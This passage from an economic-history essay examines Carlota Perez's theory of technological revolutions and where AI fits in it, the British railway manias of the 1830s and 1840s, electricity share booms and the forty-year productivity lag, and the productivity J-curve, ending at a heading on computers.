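Perez's later statements kept the golden age in the future. Her *Interviews and Podcasts* listing includes a 2010 warning about a "gilded age" and a 2011 talk that placed the production boom still ahead. In *A Sustainable Golden Age Could Lie Ahead* (2021), she said the golden age depended on governments steering growth in a green and fair direction. In 2022 she gave six reasons for the delay, three related to the nature of information technology and three to its circumstances. The main ones were China and a global financial system cut off from the productive economy. By 2024 she thought the technologies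 were ready but "the politics are not".

The dates in Perez's table suggest that a golden age should begin roughly two to 16 years after a crash. For the current revolution, that means between 2002 and 2016 if counted from the crash of 2000, or between 2010 and 2024 if counted from 2008. On Perez's own account, it began in neither period. Her *Research Project*, which describes her next book, acknowledges that this revolution "has lasted much longer" than the usual 50 to 60 years and leaves the reason as a question for the book.

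Others think deployment came on time. Ben Thompson, in the newsletter Stratechery, treated the two decades after the dot-com crash as the deployment period. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes a supporting argument that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Facebook grew by reinvesting their own profits, which is how Perez says producers behave in deployment. The disagreement arises because her definition requires both that producers direct investment and that governments tame finance and spread the gains. The first had largely happened among technology companies by the 2010s, but Perez thinks the second has not yet happened. The model is a poor guide to the current stage of a cycle if two informed readers can use it to place the same twenty years in different halves.

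### Where Perez puts AI

Perez places AI within the information revolution rather than counting it as a new one, because it depends on the internet and powerful microprocessors. In her definition, a revolution needs a cluster of connected technologies, usually including a cheap fuel or material, and a new infrastructure. She compares AI to plastics in the age of mass production and to electricity in the age of steel. In 2024 she wrote that AI might become the information revolution's third leap, after the microprocessor and the internet, and her research page now dates the start of that leap to the 2020s.

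Of the four technologies, only railways have their own revolution in Perez's scheme, so the model has no separate timetable for electricity, the internet or AI.

*A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) suggests instead that AI may be a distinct general purpose technology, comparable to steam, electricity and information technology. The forecast depends on this classification. If AI started a sixth revolution when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the intervals from start to crash for the first four revolutions in Perez's table would put its crash between 2037 and 2044. If AI belongs to the fifth revolution, the table dates the main crashes to 2000 and 2007–08 and gives no date for another. Perez herself thinks a future revolution could combine AI with biotechnology and new materials.

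In August 2025 Perez told the Financial Times columnist John Thornhill that she had "not seen a golden age happening without a crash" (*Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI*, reprinted in The Irish Times, 2025). She added that a collapse in AI shares could set off wider instability, since global debt was more than three times the world's yearly output. She gave no date or size for the fall. Her comparison with plastics does little to support the warning, because synthetic materials such as nylon came into use in the 1930s, after the crash of their technological revolution.

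If AI is one technology within a larger revolution, past booms in single technologies are a relevant comparison. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) covers some 200 booms that required a physical buildout, out of nearly 800 technologies that Gildea studied. Three in four ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. That sample is far larger than Perez's five cases.

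### Do bubbles pay for useful things?

A bubble might be worth having, even though its investors lose, if the crash leaves railways or power lines behind. Morck argues this by comparing the private and social returns on corporate research. The private return is what a company earns on its own research, and the social return adds what everyone else gains, such as rivals who copy the idea and customers who pay less. Morck puts the private return at 10% to 15% a year and the social return at well over 40%.

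Suppose a £100 project would earn its company £8 a year and other people £32 a year (invented figures). Investors want 10%, so the company turns it down, and society loses a 40% return. During a mania, investors stop insisting on 10%, so the company goes ahead. Its shareholders get £2 a year less than they would normally require, and other people gain £32 a year.

Governments can try to close the gap with patents and subsidies, but Morck doubts that either works well. Patents can block later inventors, and officials struggle to pick the right projects. Investors can't pick them reliably either, because nobody can know the future prices and sales needed to value a project. Instead, investors copy each other, which floods a whole industry with money, good projects and bad alike. The historian T.S. Ashton, whom Morck quotes, thought Britain's canal mania wasted resources but did more good than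 harm, because it ended the fear of local famine.

Morck cites one explicit test, a 2012 model by the economist Kevin Lansing in which a technology bubble benefits society if the social return is more than 2.5 times the private return. With private returns of 10% to 15%, the social return would have to exceed 25% to 37.5%, and Morck's estimates are above that range. But they are averages for company research, and a mania adds projects that companies had previously rejected, which are probably worse than average. In Morck's data, social returns fell from the mid-1990s as investment surged, although they stayed around 60% or higher. One study that Morck cites also found little or no gap between social and private returns in general machinery, so the argument that bubbles benefit society is weak for some industries. It is weaker still for physical infrastructure, because the estimates measure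 returns on research and most of the money in a buildout goes into construction.

A fair test would also need an estimate of what investors would have built without the mania. The British railways of the 1830s show that useful lines could raise money during a depression and still repay their investors.

The investors Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber go further in their book *Boom*. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's review, *On the Bubble* (2025), they see a bubble as a shared bet on a particular future, which persuades many people to commit at once and pays for far more trial and error than cautious investors would. They accept that the losses come with the benefits. Their cases include the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the semiconductor. The first two were government projects with no shares to collapse, so they are evidence that heavy, coordinated spending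 can solve hard problems, but they provide little evidence on whether a bubble's benefits justify a stock-market crash. All three are also famous successes, so they don't show how often such bets fail.

How much a crash leaves behind depends on how long the assets last. Telecoms companies left fibre that later owners could use. New York's plank roads rotted in four or five years. AI chips also have short lives, though the buildings and power connections around them last longer.

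Debt can do more damage than wasted investment. Morck cites estimates that financial crises reduce long-run output by 2% to 10%, and that the American bailouts of 2008 cost 3.5% of a year's output. Losses on shares fall only on the shareholders unless they borrowed to buy. When borrowers default, banks cut lending even to sound firms. Small investors borrowed heavily in the 1920s and much less in the 1990s, which helps explain why the dot-com crash did less harm than the 1929 crash.

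The dot-com bubble may have cost more than it seems. Morck thinks it plausibly led to the 2008 crisis, because central banks often cut interest rates after a stock-market crash, and cheap loans then inflate property prices. Perez also links the two events. If they are right, some of the cost of 2008 should be counted as a cost of the internet's infrastructure, and it is much harder to argue that the bubble paid for itself.

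Critics of the AI boom also focus on the danger of a financial bubble. Thornhill (2025), in *AI's double bubble trouble*, reports that technology executives distinguish a "good" industrial bubble from a "bad" financial one, and thinks AI is probably both. New Left Review's *Awaiting the Crash?* describes a bubble in AI shares resting on a more worrying one in credit. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) adds that losses from a crash would reach well beyond banks and venture capitalists.

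Morck proposes letting people speculate with their own money but limiting how much they can borrow. Governments have tried this. The United States, for example, restricted borrowing to buy shares after 1929. Such limits are hardest to keep during booms, when they matter most, because small investors want a share of the gains, banks want the business, and officials tend to give way to both.

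## British railways: the demand needed to pay for the track

British railway shares rose steeply and then fell in both the 1830s and the 1840s, but only the railways of the 1830s repaid their investors. Because the country and the technology were the same, comparing the two booms can show which figures separated a good investment from a bad one.

*Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives the most detailed account. The capital totals below are from *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022), and the costs per mile are from *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012).

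| | Boom of the 1830s | Boom of the 1840s |
|---|---|---|
| Miles that Parliament authorised | Roughly 1,000 (Joseph Schumpeter's count) | About 8,000 in 1844–46, then 1,354 in 1847 |
| Capital that investors paid in | About £80 million | About £160 million by 1850 |
| Cost per mile | About £35,000, roughly twice the estimates | £30,000 to £40,000, against estimates of about £20,000 |
| Peak yearly investment as a share of national output | 2.0% in 1839 | 7.3% in 1847 |
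| Yearly return that promoters promised | 10% to 15% | About 7% in official estimates, though many investors hoped for 10% |

### The boom that paid

In 1835 the case for long railways rested mainly on one 30-mile line, between Liverpool and Manchester, where passengers had proved willing to pay for speed. The philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote in 1836 that it seemed absurd to suppose both the Great Western and the London and Southampton could pay. A year later John Ramsay McCulloch, a leading British economist, doubted that even half of the railway projects would give a decent return for a long time. By the end of 1843 both of the lines Mill had named were paying well, as were almost all the others.

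The sceptics were right about costs, which on most lines came to about twice the estimates. Shareholders had to cover the difference through further instalments, known as calls. After a £2 deposit on a £50 share, a company might call for another £3 to £5 every few months. A shareholder who ignored a call could lose the shares or face a lawsuit, so most of the money went in after the excitement had died down. In January 1840, the market valued a large group of main lines, excluding the three best-established companies, at £14.9 million, although investors had paid in £18.0 million.

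Odlyzko reports that between early 1843 and mid-1847, the average dividend of 52 established railways rose from 4.3% to more than 7% of the money invested in them. Government bonds paid about 3% in mid-1847.

These returns were possible because the revenue forecasts were right, even though the cost forecasts were wrong. Promoters hired specialists called traffic takers, who posted observers beside the road to count coaches day and night for two weeks. The traffic takers assumed that twice as many people would travel by train as by coach and that each would pay two old pence a mile (240 old pence made a pound). For goods, they counted only what already travelled by road.

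Odlyzko attributes this method's accuracy to luck, because its errors cancelled out. On the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway, 50% more passengers travelled in the first half of 1843 than the 1838 forecast implied. But they paid 35% less per mile and their trips were 20% shorter, so passenger revenue was about a fifth below the forecast. Traffic kept growing, which the method did not allow for, and by 1844–45 the line's results were within 6% of the forecast.

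The returns forecast in the 1830s also left a wide margin for error. The average forecast for nineteen lines that Parliament authorised in 1836 was 11.7%. If the lines had cost twice as much as planned and earned the same profit, the return would have halved to 5.9%. Actual dividends in 1845 were between 5% and 6%, when investors considered 5% a good return on shares.

### The boom that did not

That success set off the next boom. Parliament authorised 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Mill had changed his mind about railways by then. He was the first subscriber to a proposed line in south London, which attracted too few others to pay even for the preliminary work.

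The best-known index of railway share prices fell 64%, from 167.9 in summer 1845 to 60.5 at the end of 1849. The novelist Charlotte Brontë and her sisters had put most of their small inheritance into the York and North Midland Railway. Its £50 shares had once sold for £120, and by the end of 1849 they were worth £20.

A committee of that company's shareholders calculated what each generation of its lines earned after interest on debt. Lines authorised before 1845 earned 7.65%, those from 1845 earned 4.15%, and those from 1846 earned 0.07%. This was one badly run company, but average revenue per mile also fell across the industry, from £3,470 in 1845 to £2,100 in 1849 by Odlyzko's estimate. Promoters had forecast about £2,000 per mile for the new lines, which seem to have earned £1,000 to £1,500.

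The East Anglian Railway shows how the errors in cost and revenue combined. Its promoters told Parliament that the line would cost £8,786 per mile and bring in £1,070 per mile each year, about 12% of its cost. It actually cost £18,342 per mile. In 1855, after several years of normal service, it brought in £687 per mile, less than 4% of its cost, before running expenses.

Odlyzko argues that fraud, which many histories blame for the railways' poor returns, hid those returns for a while but did not cause them. There was plenty of fraud. In 1849 investigators showed that George Hudson, who ran the York and North Midland and was the most powerful man in the industry, had falsified accounts and stolen from shareholders. But construction costs stayed high after the collapse, when shareholders were watching closely and had brought in professional accountants. Honestly run companies also saw their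 profits fall, because they too had built unprofitable branches.

### The test a reader of 1845 could have run

Odlyzko argues that anyone with a newspaper, a standard reference book and ordinary arithmetic could have foreseen the losses. They could have calculated how much revenue the railways would need once the new lines opened, then considered whether travellers and traders could provide it.

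**Capital.** On 17 November 1845 *The Times* printed a table compiled by Spackman. Working railways had raised £71 million, and companies with lines under construction had permission to raise £51 million in shares. Promoters had proposed another 1,263 projects that would need £563 million, though even enthusiasts expected Parliament to reject many of them. By August 1846 Parliament had authorised a further £95 million in shares, which brought the total raised or authorised to £217 million, so £200 million was a cautious minimum. The high estimate is £400 million, the cost of 20,000 miles of railway at the promised £20,000 per mile. It is based on the widespread belief that railways would replace most of Britain's 25,000 miles of main toll roads.

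**Return.** Investors talked constantly of dividends of 10%, which a few lines were paying.

Promoters in the 1830s assumed that running a railway would use up a third of its revenue. By 1845 the share was nearer 42%, so using a third favours the investors' case by lowering the demand needed to pay for the track.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | £200 million | £400 million |
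| Profit needed for a 10% return | £20 million | £40 million |
| Revenue needed if a third goes on running costs | £30 million | £60 million |
| Railway revenue in 1845 | £6 million | £6 million |
| Growth needed by about 1850 | 5 times | 10 times |

The required growth was possible in itself, because railway revenue had grown about tenfold after the 1830s boom. But by 1845 railways already took in more than 1% of national output, and meeting the high estimate would have raised that share to over 10%.

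The traffic takers' own method gives a figure for the available revenue. Stagecoach owners paid tax according to the number of seats and the distance travelled, so the government had records of the whole industry. George Porter, head of the Board of Trade's statistical department, published the totals for 1834, before railways had taken many passengers from the roads.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
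| Distance that all coach seats travelled in 1834 | 597 million seat-miles |
| With 60% of seats filled | 358 million passenger-miles |
| Doubled for rail travel | 717 million passenger-miles |
| At two old pence per mile | £6.0 million |
| Goods revenue, at £56 for every £100 from passengers | About £3 million |
| Total | About £9 million |

Porter's totals left out coaches that ran only within Scotland, and adding them would raise passenger revenue to about £7 million. But even by 1848 the authorised railways were only about half as long as the toll roads and would not have carried all of the coach traffic, so Odlyzko lowers the figure back to £6 million.

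The result of £9 million was less than a third of the low estimate of what investors needed. It was also far below the traffic takers' forecasts for individual lines, which added up to about £25 million for the whole industry. That total was probably too high because the forecasts counted the same travellers more than once. As an invented example, suppose 100 people a day travel by coach between two towns, and promoters plan three railways nearby. The traffic taker for each railway counts the same 100 people and forecasts 200 passengers, so the three forecasts add up to 600, although the method allows only 200 in total. Double counting mattered much less in the 1830s, when there were few competing lines.

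As a forecast, £9 million was too low. Railways took in £14.4 million in 1851, about 60% more, on a shorter network than the calculation assumed. The traffic takers' method assumed that traffic would jump once when a line opened and then stay flat, but the economy grew, and goods brought in £6.9 million instead of the predicted £3 million. The test's warning was still correct, because actual revenue was less than half of the £30 million that investors needed on the low estimate.

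The 10% return is the most debatable assumption, since investors would have accepted less. A fairer way to compare the two booms is to use 5% for both and divide revenue by the yearly cost of owning and running the railways. This ratio, called **coverage**, is 1 when investors receive exactly the return they require. The table uses Odlyzko's figures, with running costs assumed to be 42% of revenue throughout.

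| £ million | 1845 | 1851 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital invested in railways | 71 | 253 | 348 |
| 5% return on that capital | 3.6 | 12.7 | 17.4 |
| Running costs | 2.6 | 6.0 | 11.1 |
| Revenue | 6.1 | 14.4 | 26.4 |
| **Coverage** | **1.0** | **0.77** | **0.93** |

The lines from the 1830s were just paying their way in 1845. The enlarged network was not paying its way in 1851 and still fell slightly short in 1860. Someone making the same calculation in 1846, with £200 million of capital and £9 million of revenue, would have predicted coverage of 0.65.

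A simpler check would have given the same warning. The projects that Parliament authorised in 1845 had forecast a profit of £2.85 million on £40.9 million of share capital, or 7%. Since costs had doubled in the 1830s, investors could have halved that to 3.5%, barely more than a government bond paid. The same check gives 5.9% for the lines of 1836, so it would have distinguished the successful boom of the 1830s from the unsuccessful one of the 1840s.

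### Who had the figures, and why they made little difference

Most of these numbers were public. Porter's book came out in 1838, with a new edition in 1847, and other newspapers reprinted summaries of Spackman's table. The government's systematic railway statistics begin with 1843. In November 1845 the latest full-year revenue figure was £5.0 million, for 1844, and using it would not have changed the conclusion. The main number missing was a reliable yearly figure for national output, which the test doesn't need.

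Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer on science, came closest to running the test at the time. In the *Edinburgh Review* of October 1846 he supposed that all 9,000 miles of railway then open or authorised were in operation. Existing lines needed £3,000 per mile a year to pay about 5%, so the whole system would need £27 million a year, and passenger numbers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. Lardner did not take the subject further, for lack of space.

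By the end of 1846 investors had paid in £126 million of the £246 million they would invest by 1850, so a warning that autumn could still have saved a great deal of money. Odlyzko found only one British editor or reviewer who may have noticed the passage, and at least two Americans who understood it. Lardner was also easy to dismiss, because shortly before a steamship crossed the Atlantic he had argued that none could, and he had then fled abroad with another man's wife.

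More influential critics made a different argument. *The Times*, *The Economist* and the wealthy merchant and MP James Morrison all warned that railway building would drain money from the rest of the economy. None of them said the new lines would be unprofitable. Morrison even complained that railways would earn too much, which must have encouraged people to buy shares.

Morrison also made one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. In 1846 he suggested that railways might be earning £28 million a year within 20 or 30 years, equal to a 5% return on £560 million. Investment reached £560 million in 1872 and profits reached £28 million in 1875. Railway investors were counting on profits of that size within about five years, but Morrison doesn't seem to have noticed how much sooner they expected them.

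Investors also relied on a misleading measure of success. Companies often said that traffic had exceeded the most optimistic expectations, and they usually meant the number of passengers. The Midland Railway carried 1.81 million passengers in 1845, against estimates of 551,000 for its lines. But people were making shorter trips at lower fares, so revenue across the industry had only just matched forecasts. Shareholders who believed that traffic takers, who prepared the forecasts, were always too cautious treated a forecast return of 7% as a minimum. In 1846 Parliament stopped requiring official revenue estimates.

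Robert Lucas Nash published the most thorough analyses of railway finances available to the public in the late 1840s. *The collapse of the Railway Mania, the development of capital markets* (Odlyzko, 2011) reports that people at the time credited him with setting off a fall in the market. His work therefore changed opinion, but only after investors had paid for most of the track. They had put in £167 million by the end of 1847 and £204 million by the end of 1848. Companies were still building in 1850, because finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it for none.

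### Were the investors irrational?

Odlyzko concludes that the market was grossly inefficient because investors ignored public information that should have lowered prices. He says the same of the long-distance fibre networks of the 1990s. Others think railway investors behaved more sensibly.

Experienced investors supplied a large proportion of the capital, which doesn't fit well with the usual account of a mania driven by novices. Businesspeople and people who lived near a line chose projects with higher returns than inexperienced investors did. Railway insiders did worse than other experienced groups, so they probably weren't using private knowledge to exploit other investors. This is good evidence that investors could tell better lines from worse ones, but not that they judged the industry as a whole correctly. Someone who picks the best of many overbuilt railways can still lose money.

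Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, argues that investors were rational but short-sighted, and that share prices correctly reflected dividend changes in the near future but not those further ahead. This fits what happened in August 1846, when the chairman of the newly merged London and North Western Railway told shareholders that he personally thought the company could not keep up its dividend. Its shares sold for £234 to £236 the day before he spoke and about £223 the day after.

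This finding is compatible with Odlyzko's evidence. Established railways were still raising their dividends until mid-1847, so prices based on the next year or two of dividends were reasonable in 1845. The demand test applied to around 1850, when all the new lines would have opened. *The Economist* noted at the end of 1848 that for four years people had discussed what affected the immediate value of railways more than their permanent value. The two sides mostly disagree about whether to call it rational to ignore a simple, important calculation that hardly anyone was making.

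Companies sold shares for a deposit and collected the rest later in calls, which made a short-term view more attractive. Suppose a buyer pays a £2 deposit on a £20 share (invented figures). If the market comes to expect the fully paid share to be worth £21, the buyer can sell for £3, a 50% profit. If the expected value falls to £19, the buyer has lost half the deposit and still owes £18 in calls. Partly paid shares therefore magnified gains and losses, as buying with borrowed money does.

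Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that partly paid shares amplified the boom in new companies. They later made the losses worse, because shareholders struggled to pay the calls on shares that were falling in value, and were much more likely to default when a share was worth less than the cost of keeping it.

*Leveraging the British Railway Mania* finds that partly paid shares did not become overpriced, even though small deposits may have increased demand for them. It suggests this was because promoters met the demand by creating many more shares. If so, much of the excess in the 1840s increased the number of railways rather than share prices, and someone watching only prices would have underestimated the boom. The mileage that Parliament authorised each year, which was public, was 50 times as high in 1846 as in 1843.

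The earlier boom also gave investors a reason to distrust pessimists. McCulloch had been predicting poor returns for railway shareholders since 1832. Shareholders who had ignored him in 1837 and made money had little reason to listen when he wrote in 1846 that a large proportion of the latest schemes would ruin the people behind them. This time he was right, though he never supported either warning with a calculation.

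### What the railways did afterwards

The lines from the 1840s turned out to be very useful. Goods overtook passengers as the main source of revenue in 1852, and the network grew from about 6,600 miles in 1850 to 10,000 in 1860. Britain's economy grew quickly and fairly steadily for about 25 years from 1850, and people have argued ever since about how much of that growth was due to railways. By 1905 railways in Britain and Ireland were taking in £109 million a year, well above the £60 million that the optimists of 1845 had needed them to earn by about 1850.

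Odlyzko describes a third railway boom in the 1860s, when investors put in about £170 million, mostly within four years. Few people wanted ordinary railway shares by then, so promoters relied more on bonds and on preference shares, whose owners receive dividends before ordinary shareholders do. This boom also ended in heavy losses, but it added about 5,000 miles of track.

Some of the track was unnecessary. The economist Mark Casson designed an alternative network for 1914 that would have given the same service with 13,000 miles instead of 20,000, at about three-quarters of the construction cost. He blames the excess on poor planning in the 1840s. Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, accepts the estimate but doubts that government planners would have done better. Most people in the 1840s, including Prime Minister Robert Peel, wanted straight lines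 between major cities, but most of the traffic turned out to be local. The losses of the 1840s therefore paid for a useful but inefficient network.

A model that measured only excitement would have distinguished the two booms only by size, since both had soaring share prices, a rush of applications to Parliament, public warnings about madness, and a crash. In 1837 it would have predicted losses, and shareholders who sold on that basis would have missed the recovery. Someone who applied the model in 1847 after learning from that mistake would have wrongly advised shareholders to keep paying the calls on their shares.

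## Electricity: steady adoption and a forty-year wait for productivity

Electricity shares went through three booms over half a century, in lighting companies in 1882, in equipment makers and electricity suppliers around 1890, and in holding companies in the 1920s. Prices fell steeply after each boom. American factories kept adding electric motors throughout, but national figures show little gain in productivity until the 1920s, about forty years after Thomas Edison first sold electric power in 1882.

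### The Brush boom of 1882

Early electric lighting used either arc lamps or incandescent bulbs. Arc lamps suited streets and railway stations but were far too bright for rooms, which needed the bulbs that Edison and the English inventor Joseph Swan had recently demonstrated. The Anglo-American Brush company owned the rights outside North America to a well-regarded arc system that the American Charles Brush had designed. It sold regional licences to other new companies, which raised their own money from the public.

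Kennedy and Delargy (2025) calculate in *The False Start* that 39 electrical ventures raised £2.2 million in London in 1882, about half of it for Brush and its sixteen licensees. Edison raised only about £370,000 before 1886. In July 1882 a London correspondent reported in the New Zealand Herald's *Electric Lighting* that £4 Brush shares had sold for £39. By early 1884 Brush's partly paid shares were worth £1, although their owners had paid £8 on each. Shares in the most important licensee, Hammond, fell from £12 in June 1882 to £3 at the end of the year.

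On 20 May 1882 *The Economist* reported that the stock market had valued Brush at £1,721,000 four days earlier, about seven times the £238,000 shareholders had paid in. The newspaper accepted that electric light was probably a great invention, but expected competition between rival systems to keep shareholders from getting rich. *Shorting the Future?* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2020) notes that in December the newspaper predicted the investment would eventually bear fruit, though not for the people who had bought in 1882. *The Economist* got both predictions right by treating the future of the technology and of the shares as separate questions.

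Brush's directors made the collapse much worse. In August 1882 they paid out the licensees' money as a special dividend of 100% and gave themselves a bonus based on it. In December they unexpectedly called on shareholders to pay more on their shares so that the company could repay undisclosed bank loans. The directors and their allies held fully paid shares, so they owed nothing. Outsiders could have looked up how much remained to be paid on their own shares, but they could not have known about the loans. By the end of 1885 all but one of the licensees had gone into liquidation, and their shareholders recovered less than a tenth of their money.

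Many historians blame Britain's slow progress afterwards on the Electric Lighting Act of August 1882, which let local councils buy out private electricity companies after 21 years. Kennedy and Delargy's 2020 study found that the Act had no perceptible effect on the industry's launch. Councils later bought fourteen companies from their shareholders, who earned an average of about 12.8% a year. They bought another three from liquidators, and the shareholders of those companies got nothing. Kennedy and Delargy's 2025 study does count local regulation as a long-term obstacle, because power stations became cheaper as they grew beyond the needs of a single town.

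British customers kept buying electric light after the crash, but in small orders. Robert Hammond's company lit mine shafts, woollen factories and Brighton station, then closed in 1885 because nobody would put up more money. Large-scale supply began only in 1888. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that by the end of the 1930s British factories had roughly caught up with American factories in how widely they used electric power.

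### The American crashes of 1893 and 1929

In 1892 Edison's company and its main rival merged to form General Electric, whose shares lost more than half their value in the financial panic of 1893. Meanwhile, the capacity of electric motors in American factories grew about thirtyfold, from 16,000 horsepower in 1889 to 475,000 in 1899 (Devine 1982, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*). Because these figures are ten years apart, they don't show whether factory owners paused their orders during the panic, but any pause was too short to stop the growth.

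Utilities had a sound engineering reason to merge. Larger steam turbines cost less per unit of power, but a utility needed many customers to benefit from them. Samuel Insull, who took over the Chicago Edison Company in 1893, built that customer base by combining small utilities into one system.

By the 1920s financiers were doing this through holding companies, which own enough shares in other companies to control them. David and Wright credit regulatory changes with helping investors' money reach these companies, which ran the regional networks that supplied cheap power. But a holding company that borrows to buy its shares can lose most of its profit in a fairly ordinary bad year for the underlying business. In this invented example, a utility earns $8 million a year and pays $3 million of it in interest.

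| $ million | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Utility's earnings | 8 | 6 |
| Interest on the utility's debt | 3 | 3 |
| Interest on the holding company's debt | 2 | 2 |
| **Left for the holding company's shareholders** | **3** | **1** |

The utility's earnings fall by a quarter, and the holding company's shareholders lose two-thirds of their income. Many holding companies owned other holding companies, which added more layers of debt.

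After a steep run-up, the Dow Jones index of utility shares fell from about 145 in September 1929 to under 17 in July 1932, a loss of almost 90%. But factory owners had 32% more electric motor capacity in 1939 than in 1929, and electricity's share of the power driving their machines rose from 78% to 86%. These figures include all the motors that factories owned, many of which stood idle during the Depression, but manufacturers did not go back to steam.

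### Three ways to run a factory

A typical factory in 1880 had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long steel shafts along the ceiling. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows beneath them. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, cites estimates that turning the shafts used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

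At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. One motor at a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms this way. The mill could now use power from a dam some distance away, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

In the 1890s some factory owners began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors. Workers could switch off the groups they weren't using, and factories typically burned 20% to 25% less coal. But this group drive saved little money, because fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production. A factory that spent 3% of its costs on fuel and cut its coal use by a quarter would have lowered its total costs by only 0.75%.

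Unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor, mattered far more. With no overhead shafts, engineers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and cranes could carry materials anywhere in the building. Rooms were also cleaner and better lit. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. Manufacturers with good results were probably keener to report them, so the average gain may have been smaller. But even a gain of a few per cent would have been worth much more than the saving on coal.

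Manufacturers therefore knew about the main benefit by 1901, yet unit drive became the most common method only in the late 1910s and 1920s. One reason was that replacing a serviceable factory was often unprofitable. Unit drive also needed far more motors, and their total capacity was often five to seven times as large as under group drive. Each motor had to handle its own machine's maximum load, whereas a group-drive motor had to supply only the average load of its machines.

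The machines were another obstacle. Toolmakers had designed them for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models for unit drive. Cheap power came later still. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. By 1919 they were buying it from utilities for 57%, and small firms that could not have afforded a power plant could use motors. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric was still recommending group drive for many purposes.

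### The surge of the 1920s

Devine's tables make it possible to compare adoption with productivity in American manufacturing. Both productivity columns are indexes that start at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electricity's share of power driving machines | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
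| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919 electricity's share more than doubled, but output per hour rose only 12%, followed by 72% in the next decade. Output per unit of capital had fallen by half over forty years, then recovered about half of that loss over the next ten. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) gives electricity's share as 10% in 1900, about twice Devine's figure for 1899, but the two sources agree closely on 1929 and 1930.

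David and Wright find that total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, grew by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a cause common to most of them.

Electricity was a likely cause, but there were others. The end of mass immigration from Europe made labour scarce, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. This gave employers good reason to use workers more efficiently, whatever powered their machines. Ford's assembly line also spread during the 1920s. David and Wright attribute the surge to electricity combined with changes in the labour market.

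Total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing also rose, from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% in 1924–37, and every group of industries began to get more output from its capital. Electricity therefore seems to have helped in both countries, but the much larger American gain needs another explanation. At the factory level, Damron found that North Carolina manufacturers who adopted electricity between 1905 and 1926 raised their productivity and output relative to those who did not. Better-run firms may have been more likely to adopt it, which could account for some of the difference.

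Investors in the 1920s did not have the productivity figures in the table. The economist John Kendrick published them in 1961, so the forty-year wait became visible only long after it had ended.

### The productivity J-curve

Part of a productivity lag can come from how statisticians measure productivity. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that firms adopting a general purpose technology also spend heavily on reorganisation and training, and that official statistics miss much of this spending. A factory that rearranges its machines creates something valuable, but the statistics record only the wages it pays and the goods it sells.

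Suppose a factory has 100 workers, and in the second year it assigns 10 of them to plan a new layout (invented figures).

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Workers planning the layout | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Value of goods | $100,000 | $90,000 | $115,000 |
| Value of planning, which goes uncounted | 0 | $10,000 | 0 |
| **Measured output per worker** | **$1,000** | **$900** | **$1,150** |
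| **Output per worker with planning included** | **$1,000** | **$1,000** | **$1,150** |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 28%. With the planning included, it stays level and then rises by 15%. Even the 15% is partly a return on the new layout, an asset that the factory built in year 2 and that statisticians leave out of its capital. In general, the error is roughly:

measured growth = true growth − (a × growth in uncounted investment) + (b × growth in uncounted assets)

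Here a is uncounted investment as a share of output, and b is the share of income that uncounted assets earn. Early on, firms increase their uncounted investment quickly but own few such assets, so official figures understate productivity growth. Later the investment levels off while the accumulated assets keep producing, so official figures overstate it. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs in a J shape.

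The published version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021), estimates that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level once spending related to computer hardware and software is included. Nobody observes that spending directly, so the estimate depends on how it is inferred.

Electricity fits the J-curve only loosely. In Devine's figures, output per hour rose in every decade, without an initial dip. Output per unit of capital did fall and then recover, but manufacturers were also buying a lot of ordinary machinery in those years, which could have caused the fall.

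People can also use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing result. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) places AI-assisted programming at the bottom of such a curve, arguing that software firms have adopted the tools but not yet the working practices they need. It also cites Census Bureau data from 2025 in which most firms that adopted industrial AI early had disruptions at first and improvements later. The Census data are useful because they include the recovery. A claim that an industry is at the bottom of the J is a forecast, so it needs a date by which productivity should have risen.

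### Computers and the limits of the analogy

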